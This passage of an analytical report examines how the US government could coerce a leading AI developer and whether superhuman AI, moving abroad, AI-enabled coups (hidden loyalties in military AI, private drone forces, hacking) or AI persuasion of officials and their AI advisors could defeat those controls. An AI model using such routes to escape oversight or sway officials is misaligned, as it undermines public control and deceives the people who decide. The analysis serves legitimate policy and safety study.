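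Share prices matter more. Adding the stock market boom doubles Furman's estimate to 0.6 percent, and seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT appeared. In his simulation, ending the data center boom and erasing the AI share gains lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, without a recession. He stresses that this is only one model. It may also understate the danger from debt, because technology companies increasingly rent data centers that other firms have built with borrowed money, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. If the Treasury froze the accounts of a developer that had promised its suppliers more than $500 billion, the missed payments would quickly become a problem for landlords and lenders.

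Investors were already nervous in the fall of 2026. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. The index was slightly lower still on December 4. A president who attacked a leading developer in such a market could expect to be blamed for the whole decline, including losses from before the attack.

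### Disruption and foreign competition

American businesses could probably cope with losing one developer's models today. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity still appear small. Most of that analysis dates from June 2026, and adoption is rising, so cutting off a developer's models will do more economic harm each year.

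The table compares what the main measures would cost an American government.

| Measure | Who else it hurts | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing permits or grid connections | Builders, local budgets | Low, because rivals can use the power and chips |
| Cutting power to one site | Other tenants of the building | Moderate, or high if the military uses the site |
| Halting chip imports | Every developer and cloud company | Very high |
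| Withdrawing one model | Its users | Low while other models will do |
| Freezing accounts | Suppliers, landlords, lenders | High, with a risk to debt markets |
| Cancelling government contracts | Agencies and their contractors | Months of switching |
| Seizing the company | Shareholders, customers | Very high, because of compensation and departing staff |
| Arresting an executive | Few people at first | Little money, but a failed case is embarrassing |
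| Restricting visas or clearances | Researchers at many companies | Low at first, then a growing loss of talent |

Officials also worry about helping China. On June 8, 2026, former White House AI czar David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Four days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that took Fable 5 offline. The order did not stop training or other developers' work, so it used up much less of the lead than an 18-day halt to all American AI work, which would have used up 7 to 10 percent.

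Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places move faster, according to the summary in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). A company has an obvious interest in making this argument. The argument's strength depends on how far the next American developer is behind the leader. Suppose the leading developer is seven months ahead of China and its closest American rival is five months ahead. Shutting down the leader would reduce the country's lead from seven months to five. If the rival were level with China, the country would lose its entire lead.

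Even a government with few internal opponents has to consider such costs. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public offering two days before its shares were due to begin trading. They then investigated or fined many of the country's largest internet companies, and Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion during 2021. In March 2022, with share prices still falling, the government promised to finish the campaign soon and support the markets.

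### How much the government needs the developer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government and a developer can depend on each other. During the negotiations, a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "these guys are that good" (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). In April, weeks after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the White House was discussing how other agencies could use its new model, Mythos Preview. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it, according to two people quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access because the model was so good at hacking. The NSA had no equal substitute, so it kept using the model while the Pentagon argued in court that using Anthropic's tools was dangerous.

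The test of reserves and replacements also applies to the government. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which let it keep using the old system while it installed new ones. It had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work by mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). In September it expected to finish moving classified work by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Korean outlet iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon missed its overall deadline by weeks because so many of its systems used Claude. Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months, but the military was never without AI, and an immediate ban would have disrupted its work far more.

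Rival developers made this possible. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies, and then an eighth, to put their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes startups suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors. The Pentagon has fewer alternatives than the eight agreements suggest, because several of those companies mainly sell chips or cloud services. Only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, could plausibly replace a leading general-purpose model.

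The next dispute should disrupt the Pentagon less. According to PYMNTS, it has cut the approval time for AI on classified networks from 18 months or more to under three, and it says it wants to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. But having several suppliers helps only if at least one of them accepts the terms that the others refuse. It also helps less when one developer is far ahead, because an agency that drops models a year better than any others loses a year of progress, however quickly it installs the replacement.

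Punishing one supplier can also frighten the others. In October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling for the Pentagon, warning that it would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). A company that fears this treatment may charge the military more, or keep its best products for civilian customers. There is little sign of that yet, since eight companies signed up within about two months of the designation.

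### Divided authority

Officials in different parts of the US government often want different things from the same developer. One official told Axios in April, "There's progress with the White House. There's not progress with [the Department of] War," and added that the Energy Department wanted Anthropic's help because it worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid. The two courts that reviewed the Pentagon's designations came to opposite conclusions.

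California and New York have passed their own laws on the most capable models, and legislators in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar ones (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). By contrast, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill on November 19 to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, though the House has not yet approved it (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). Meanwhile, communities across the country are turning against data centers.

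These divisions protect a developer much better against a long campaign than against a sudden order. To seize a company and run it, a president needs Congress to fund it, judges to allow it and several agencies to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter on its own. Anthropic's good relations with the White House in April did not prevent the letter in June.

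Divided authority also makes it hard for the government to offer a reliable deal. The Pentagon cannot promise that Commerce will leave a developer alone, and neither can bind a state attorney general or the next president. A developer that expects more demands after each concession has less reason to make the first one. It may also consider moving to another country.

### Redwood Research's case that developers cannot leave

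*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 article from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the executive branch could easily stop a leading developer from moving abroad in a way that would end American leverage over it. Such a move would require taking the company's chips, staff, money and intellectual property out of the country. A new headquarters in London would not be enough if the company still rented its chips from Amazon.

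The government could require a developer to get a license before taking its chips abroad, and could refuse to grant one, because export law treats carrying a controlled item across the border as an export even if nobody sells it. An attempt to move the chips secretly would fail. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a leading developer would need to move millions from buildings with known addresses, and hundreds or thousands of employees would have to plan the move together.

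IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, would let the president block the payments. A developer that stays in the country can object that its money involves no foreign interest, but one that moves abroad loses this defense because it has to buy land, hire contractors and open accounts in its new country. The president would still need to declare an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, but courts have seldom questioned such declarations. The Supreme Court's ruling against tariffs under IEEPA probably wouldn't help the developer, because Redwood's case relies on blocking transactions, not taxing them.

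Redwood Research thinks a developer that abandoned its American assets and started again abroad would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have almost all of their AI data centers in the United States, though Redwood Research acknowledges that there are no good estimates of where each developer's computing takes place. The government could threaten to cut off American equipment and software to TSMC and other manufacturers if they sold the developer replacement hardware. Any large international bank would have to choose between serving the developer and keeping its own business in the United States, so the developer would struggle even to pay its employees.

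Redwood Research expects officials, Congress and most of the public to support blocking a developer from leaving, since both parties regard the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. It also thinks blocking a move would be much easier than nationalizing a developer, which would need the consent of Congress.

Events since February have mostly supported the argument. Its claim that taking the company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal was a weak point, because it was unclear whether export controls covered model weights. The June order against Anthropic, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the first known use of its kind, showed that the Commerce Department is willing to apply those controls to models. An order covering only the weights would be easier to defend in court, but it might come too late, because a copy can leave the country in under half an hour.

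### Leaving slowly

The article is less convincing about a gradual departure. A fast-growing developer doesn't need to move its old chips, because they will soon be a small part of its fleet. If the fleet grows by a factor of g each year and the developer puts a fraction a of its new capacity abroad, the foreign share after t years is a(1 − 1/gᵗ). The table assumes that the fleet grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI computing power does, and ignores broken chips.

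| New capacity built abroad | Foreign share after one year | Foreign share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 15 percent | 21 percent |
| Half | 31 percent | 43 percent |
| All | 62 percent | 85 percent |

Each step might have a good commercial reason, such as cheap power or local opposition at home, and no single step would look like an escape. But developers have already committed to US sites for much of the next two years, so only the first row seems realistic in the short run. Cost is another obstacle. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, ten gigawatts abroad would cost $410 billion, about three times Anthropic's cash.

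The government has noticed this possibility. On November 20, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers in other countries and said his administration would not let a proposed one in Finland go ahead (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. The threat is weak as it stands, because a new tax needs a vote in Congress. Export controls would work better, since Commerce could require a license for each shipment of chips to Finland. Daly and Cooper report that the administration also issued rules that week to restrict remote access to advanced chips. The rules are meant to hold back China, but similar ones could reach a developer that moved its staff abroad and kept using American data centers remotely.

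A friendly host country would have to be rich enough to supply the electricity and willing to defy Washington. The Gulf states come closest on money. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts the region's planned data centers at $153 billion, which would pay for less than four gigawatts at American prices. But the Gulf states need American licenses for their chips and rely on the United States for their defense. European governments want more independence from American technology, yet European banks dropped International Criminal Court judges whom Washington had sanctioned. China could resist American pressure, but a developer that moved there would be under a government with fewer limits on its power. A company that moves may also remain subject to its first government, as Manus did after it left China for Singapore.

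Redwood Research mentions data centers in space only in passing, noting that the developer would still need chips. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also keeps a satellite under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it, and American companies need a federal license to launch one from anywhere in the world. Police could not raid an orbiting data center, but officials could refuse the launches and order its ground stations to close. Scale is another major obstacle, since a 300-megawatt data center in orbit would need nearly a square kilometer of solar panels, hundreds of times the area on the International Space Station.

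Employees can leave much more easily than the company can. The government has few ways to keep an American citizen in the country without a criminal case. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could go and take their own money, but doubts that they could compete using only what they remember. The French developer Mistral gives some support to both points. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in 2023, and it became Europe's best-known AI developer within about a year, but it has not caught up with the American leaders. If several hundred researchers left one developer together, they would bring more knowledge with them, and a host government might give them chips. They would still have to rebuild for a year or more while their former rivals moved ahead. Their departure would damage the United States, and it would not preserve the company.

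### Whose threats are believable

A threat is believable when the side making it would lose less by carrying it out than by giving in. The government's threats meet this condition most easily when one official can act alone, private companies have to obey, most of the damage falls on the target, and officials can reverse the measure later. The June order had all four features. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic lacked at least two, because the cloud companies could safely ignore it and obeying it would have damaged the military's own suppliers. A threat to stop all chip imports to punish one developer would be even less believable.

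A measure the government has used once can keep working as a threat. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could make it lose revenue and customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the June order reduced the chance of Anthropic going public before late May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent, mainly because the company would have to explain the new risk to regulators. Officials could get some of this effect again by hinting at another order.

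A developer's threat to leave would be believable if it had enough chips abroad to stay competitive, a host country whose banks and cloud companies would risk American sanctions, and senior staff prepared to face prosecution if they came home. No American developer is close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic is tying itself more closely to the country by applying to list on Nasdaq. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman made a milder threat, saying the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law there, but he withdrew the remark within days.

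Refusing to serve the government is a better threat than leaving the country, because the developer can carry it out without moving anything. The threat is strongest when agencies depend on the developer's models and no rival can replace them within a few months. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February and kept the support of other agencies that wanted its products, but the Pentagon then brought in competitors over the spring and summer. A developer with a much larger lead could refuse more safely, but that lead would also make officials more determined to keep its chips, weights and researchers in the country.

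## Whether superhuman AI would remove these dependencies in the short run

Superhuman AI could free a developer from its government within two years only by delaying the cutoff, stretching the developer's reserves or finding substitutes sooner. It could do much of this for staff, but much less for chips, power and buildings, which come from factories and construction crews.

### Research with few researchers

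AI already does a large share of the coding at leading developers. "Research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, is harder to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. It used eight AI research problems and allowed 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. The model proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt was the standard for judging the models.

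Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

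Real research is messier than these problems, each of which came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried roughly halved. They also had an AI model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. It found no newly invented component in those or in the human experts' submissions, so the problems may not have required invention.

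The test also leaves out choosing which problems are worth solving, and models seem weaker at such judgments. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

The best evidence from inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice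 as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts depend heavily on an uncertain estimate for one company, but even if they are a year too early, automated research would arrive within the short run.

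### Visas, arrests and signatures

Automated research would weaken immigration powers more than any others. An AI system that does research needs no visa, so a developer that lost a foreign engineer could replace most of that person's work almost at once, and S would fall from months to days. Smaller teams would also help, because a rule that bars 30 percent of staff at random removes at least one member from 94 percent of eight-person teams but only 51 percent of two-person teams. If the Commerce Department again shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of a model, as it did in June, research would slow much less.

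Replacing human researchers with AI would make the developer even more dependent on chips and electricity. Human researchers can keep thinking during a power cut, but an order to a utility or cloud company to cut off service would halt automated researchers along with their experiments.

Arrests would remain mostly effective. AI could help a company run without its chief executive, which would make removing a leader less disruptive. But if officials arrest someone to get a concession, R is still the time that person will hold out in custody, and AI does little to change that. The concession would also be worth more, because anyone able to sign for the company or unlock its systems would control an entire automated workforce.

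Superhuman AI would also make seizing the company more useful, since the main obstacle today is that researchers can resign. Models can refuse some work too, and two of Anthropic's models refused one of the eight TasteVal problems, but officials who hold the weights can retrain a model.

Some acts will still need a human being, because American law does not treat an AI system as a person:

- Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person.
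- The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports.
- A company can appear in federal court only through a licensed lawyer.
- A licensed engineer generally has to approve the plans for a large building.

Ordinary contracts are an exception, because in nearly every US state software can bind the company that uses it even if no employee has reviewed the deal. A developer could probably meet all the other requirements with a few dozen people and replace most of those people within days. The requirements would not slow the developer much, but a judge could still summon the people who fill these roles, and the police could still arrest them.

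### Chip plants, turbines and transformers

AI can speed up the thinking in a construction project, such as design, planning and fault-finding. It cannot make concrete set faster. If a project needs W months of physical work and waiting, followed or preceded by T months of thinking, and AI does the thinking k times as fast, the project takes:

W + T ÷ k

A chip plant that needs 24 months of physical work and 12 of thinking would take 25.2 months to build instead of 36 if AI did the thinking ten times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would save only about five more weeks.

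| Input | Time today | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | About 32 months for TSMC's first plant in Japan and three and a half years for its first in Arizona | Design, planning, tracing faults | Construction, toolmaking, about three months for each batch of test chips |
| Large gas turbine | Three years or more | Site engineering, the search for other sellers | Casting and machining, the queue |
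| Large transformer | Often two to three years | Design, paperwork | Winding, drying and testing, the queue |
| Data center building | Four months in a converted factory, often more than a year for a new one | Design, scheduling | Construction and wiring |

The times for chip plants run from the start of construction to volume production. AI could help most in the last stage, when engineers adjust hundreds of steps until enough chips work. Four rounds of adjustment at three months each take a year. Superhuman engineers might need only two rounds, but each would still take three months.

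The delay for turbines is mainly a queue of orders. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of close to 70 gigawatts, with waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The company also plans to expand transformer production by half, but only by 2030.

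The three largest gas turbine makers are expanding production, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). The shortage may still last a long time, since Siemens Energy thinks high demand could persist through 2035 (Penrod, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

A developer with enough money can skip much of the queue. Gas turbine buyers are already reserving factory slots years ahead, and prices have risen 50 percent (Ehsan 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). A rich company could buy another customer's slot, or use many small turbines as xAI did. In 2024 xAI also turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis into a working data center in 122 days. A developer can therefore replace a site in months if suppliers cooperate and have already made the chips and electrical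 equipment.

Suppliers would not cooperate with a developer under a government order. AI might find every spare turbine in the country, but the owners could be breaking the law by selling one to the developer. In this report's earlier example, a disconnected site took 548 days to replace. If 180 of those days were spent thinking and AI did that thinking ten times as fast, the replacement would still take 386 days, and the developer would lose 383 days of work instead of 545.

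### Six months at ten times normal speed

Suppose AI lets a developer do research at ten times the normal speed for six months. The developer would do five years' worth of research while its hardware aged only six months. The table starts with 100,000 chips and uses the growth and failure rates from the discussion of chip imports.

| | Ideas, in years of normal progress | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| After six months, with normal chip supplies | 5 | 161,000 |
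| After six months, with no new chips | 5 | 95,000 |
| After five ordinary years, with normal chip supplies | 5 | 11.9 million |

Superhuman AI would hardly change the developer's electricity supply in the short run. A turbine ordered on the first day would still take at least two and a half years to arrive, and a 300-megawatt site would need as much power as before.

Five years of ideas in six months is probably too generous an estimate, because researchers have to test ideas on chips. Even with a fixed fleet of 100,000 chips, five years of research would use 500,000 chip-years of computing, and six months provides only 50,000. If AI made each experiment 2.3 times as useful, those 50,000 would be equivalent to 115,000, still less than a quarter of the five-year total. Experiments could become much more efficient than that. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,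 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, but a company moving at twice its old speed may not yet have reached the limits it would meet at ten times its old speed.

A superhuman AI's ideas could help the developer hold out, mainly by making its software more efficient. If the developer could run its best model on 1 percent of the site's usual power, diesel that lasts two days at full load would last 200 days. Cutting the grid connection would then be a poor way to stop the developer from using that model. Police could still enter the building and switch off the generators, unless the developer had moved the model to a small site they did not know about. Training the next model would still need far more power.

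### Permits, networks, money and courts

Most of the other powers depend on decisions by people outside the company. AI could prepare the developer's side of each decision very quickly, but those people would still have to make it.

| Measure | What AI could speed up | What would still set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a permit | Applications and environmental studies | Hearings, votes and public comment periods, usually at least 30 days for a large air permit |
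| Cutting network links | Moving the service to another host | Finding a host with enough chips that will defy the order |
| Withdrawing a model | Fixing the flaw | How long officials take to trust the fix |
| Freezing accounts | Cutting costs, earning new income | Whether a bank will pay the money out |
| Court orders | Legal research and filings | The judges' calendars |

AI might help a developer most in court, where a better argument can end a measure altogether and reduce S to a few days. But the government's lawyers can use AI too, and weak arguments are not the reason judges hesitate to second-guess national security claims.

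AI could also earn a great deal of money, but that would not help a company whose accounts the Treasury had frozen.

### The case that a developer could still prevail

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the strongest case for the other side in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report on how a small group might seize a state. A developer whose AI does its own research may pull far ahead, and for a time it alone might have AI that surpasses the best humans at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Its leaders could put huge numbers of copies of that AI to work on taking power.

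Human plotters have always needed help from many people, any of whom might refuse or inform the authorities. AI could do much of that work without either risk. On this view, the developer's continued need for a utility and a bank hardly matters, because the developer could take control of the government that gives them orders.

The report describes three broad routes to power, and they affect the chokepoints in different ways.

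| Route | How it would work | What happens to the chokepoints |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | The group gains control of AI systems that the armed forces use, perhaps through loyalties hidden in training | Orders against the developer fail because the state's own forces do not carry them out |
| A private force | The group designs and builds its own weapons, such as drones and robots | They remain until the force can control suppliers and police across the country |
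| Dismantling checks from within | People in high office use AI to weaken courts, elections and the civil service | They still work, but officials no longer use them against the developer |

The first and last routes depend on the state. A hidden loyalty in an AI system has no effect until the armed forces buy the system, approve it and give it an important job. Militaries are moving in that direction, and xAI's Grok already helps with targeting, but soldiers will probably still control most weapons for the next two years. A president who is dismantling checks on his own power doesn't need to defeat the chokepoints, because he controls many of them. A company's leaders would need such a president as a partner, and he could turn on them.

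Only the private force works mainly from outside the state. It is more plausible than it once was, since Ukraine made more than a million small drones in 2024, largely from commercial parts. But a company would need factories, explosives and places to test its weapons, and many outsiders could notice. Driving the police away from a data center would not make the utility supply power or TSMC ship chips. The force would have to control much of the country to compel domestic suppliers, and it still could not reach foreign ones.

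Superhuman hacking might remotely disrupt the communications and records that officials need to carry out an order, which would lengthen D. But engineers can still open breakers by hand, and marshals can deliver a judge's order on paper. Widespread disruption would also threaten the developer's own suppliers and leave no doubt that the country faced an emergency.

### The government's own AI

The government would have its own AI, since several rival developers already supply the Pentagon and the June executive order gives officials early access to some models. Officials could use these models to draft orders, trace money, defend networks and look for hidden data centers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that no one has sole access to them.

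This protection depends on how far the leader has pulled ahead. If one developer did research at ten times normal speed for six months while its rivals stayed at normal speed, its lead would grow by four and a half years of normal progress. A rival's model would then be a poor substitute for the leader's. The government could demand the leader's own model, but the company might keep its best model for internal use and offer an older one. No federal law in force in early December 2026 gave officials a general right to inspect a company's unreleased models.

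However, officials do not need equally good AI to use force. The data center has a known address, and police and utility engineers are already nearby. Even a brilliant plan for resisting them would need people or machines on site to carry it out. Officials can also act early. In June, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, while a company would need months to turn new ideas into weapons or power plants. If the government acted during those months, the developer would be nearly as exposed as developers are today.

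### Whether officials would notice in time

The government has to know that the lead is growing before it can act. Faster research on existing chips would give few outward signs. The developer would not need new buildings, turbines or unusual orders, and its data center would look ordinary in satellite images and electricity readings.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' research abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. If AI progress were ten times faster than normal, eleven weeks would span roughly two years of progress at the normal rate, so a similar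 study would be badly out of date when it appeared.

Regular reporting has the same problem. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. If AI progress were ten times faster than normal, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen between reports.

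Much slower progress has already surprised specialists. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI progress. Even the most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4 percent, yet 1.7 is the figure they now infer from METR's report. Officials with less expertise and less access could easily be slower to react.

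If the government noticed late, it would lose its best chance to stop the research, and a foreign rival might steal the results in the meantime. The delay alone would not take away the government's power to shut down the site, because the developer would still need the same chips and electricity, and any large effort to replace them would be visible. Delay becomes much more dangerous if the government uses the time to put the developer's AI in charge of government weapons and communications, or if the officials who could order a shutdown have come to trust the company too much to do so.

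## Whether AI persuasion could stop officials from acting

A government can use any of its powers over a developer only if an official decides to use it and others, such as bank staff and utility engineers, carry out the decision. A developer whose AI could talk these people out of acting would not need another way to block the power.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument about an AI pursuing its own goals. Such an AI would still depend on human industry for energy and hardware, but it might persuade the people who control them, much as an intelligent adult can talk a child into something against the child's interests. According to the paper, the danger is greatest where power is concentrated; for example, an AI might win over a dictator by offering technological or political advantages. That example is largely a bargain, which companies have always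 been able to strike with officials, whereas superhuman persuasion would mean changing officials' minds without giving them anything.

A developer might use persuasion in three ways. It could shift public opinion until officials feared the voters' reaction, persuade the particular officials who hold a power, or bias the AI systems that advise those officials, who might then not know that anyone was trying to influence them. Persuasion that works early enough prevents an order. Later, it can lengthen the onset delay, D, if officials hesitate, or shorten S if they withdraw the order.

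### Experiments on political opinions

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Conversations with AI have a larger effect. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues paired 2,306 Americans with chatbots that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and reached double digits in a Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views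 on it.

To test what makes a model persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and rate their agreement with a statement before and after. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training increased its effect by about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The best combination of these methods moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

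The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims but were less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, 29.7 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because a model that the researchers told to invent information made more of them without becoming more persuasive.

Tailoring arguments to the listener has had mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. It had no clear advantage without those facts, and its advantage with them was not statistically significant on topics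 where people held strong opinions. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customized messages were not clearly better than a generic one. In the much larger British experiments, personalization added less than half a point.

Newer models are more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than short campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested later models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The models raised support for a pro-immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Telling models to use facts and evidence made some more persuasive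 but made OpenAI's less so.

AI can also persuade people better than experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Practicing against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent about 90 seconds apart. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

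### Changing the public's mind

If a tenth of voters had a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, the average across all voters would shift by 1.3 points at first, and the shift would fall to about 0.2 points some months later. That might decide a close local vote on a data center, but it would not overturn a large majority. Most of the government's fastest powers over a developer, such as an "is informed" letter, don't require a vote.

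Campaigns usually struggle to get people to talk about politics for 14 minutes, the median length of the conversations in the debater experiment. A leading developer has an advantage because many people already use its chatbot, and many trust what chatbots tell them. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* describes a Polish survey in which more than 75 percent of respondents considered information from AI neutral, and nearly one in five said they had changed an opinion after using a chatbot. However, outside researchers could test a public chatbot for a new slant in the developer's favor, and the government could order the developer to withdraw the chatbot.

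Users may also defend a model without any campaign by the developer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Unhappy customers put less pressure on a government than on a company, but an order to withdraw a widely loved model could still quickly become unpopular.

### From paid volunteers to officials

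None of these experiments involved officials deciding whether to use a coercive power. The participants were paid volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds. An official considering whether to freeze a developer's accounts has legal duties, colleagues, superiors and a staff that can spend days checking the developer's claims. Rival companies may also be giving the official opposing advice, written with the help of equally persuasive AI.

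Knowledge gives a little protection against AI persuasion. In the debater experiment, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less-informed ones. Officials can also be open to ordinary evidence. In an experiment published in 2021, economists told a random group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The policy was cheap and uncontroversial, so this result is weak evidence of how a mayor would respond to a request to ignore a danger.

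A change of opinion may also not change behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. It raised signing rates by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. This suggests that AI would have more success encouraging a doubtful official to wait than persuading a determined one not to act. Waiting is also easy to justify, since an official can ask for another legal opinion.

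Persuasion whose effects fade within months could still be enough for a developer that needed to delay officials for only a few weeks. To hold them back for two years, the developer would have to keep persuading them and start again with a successor whenever one left office.

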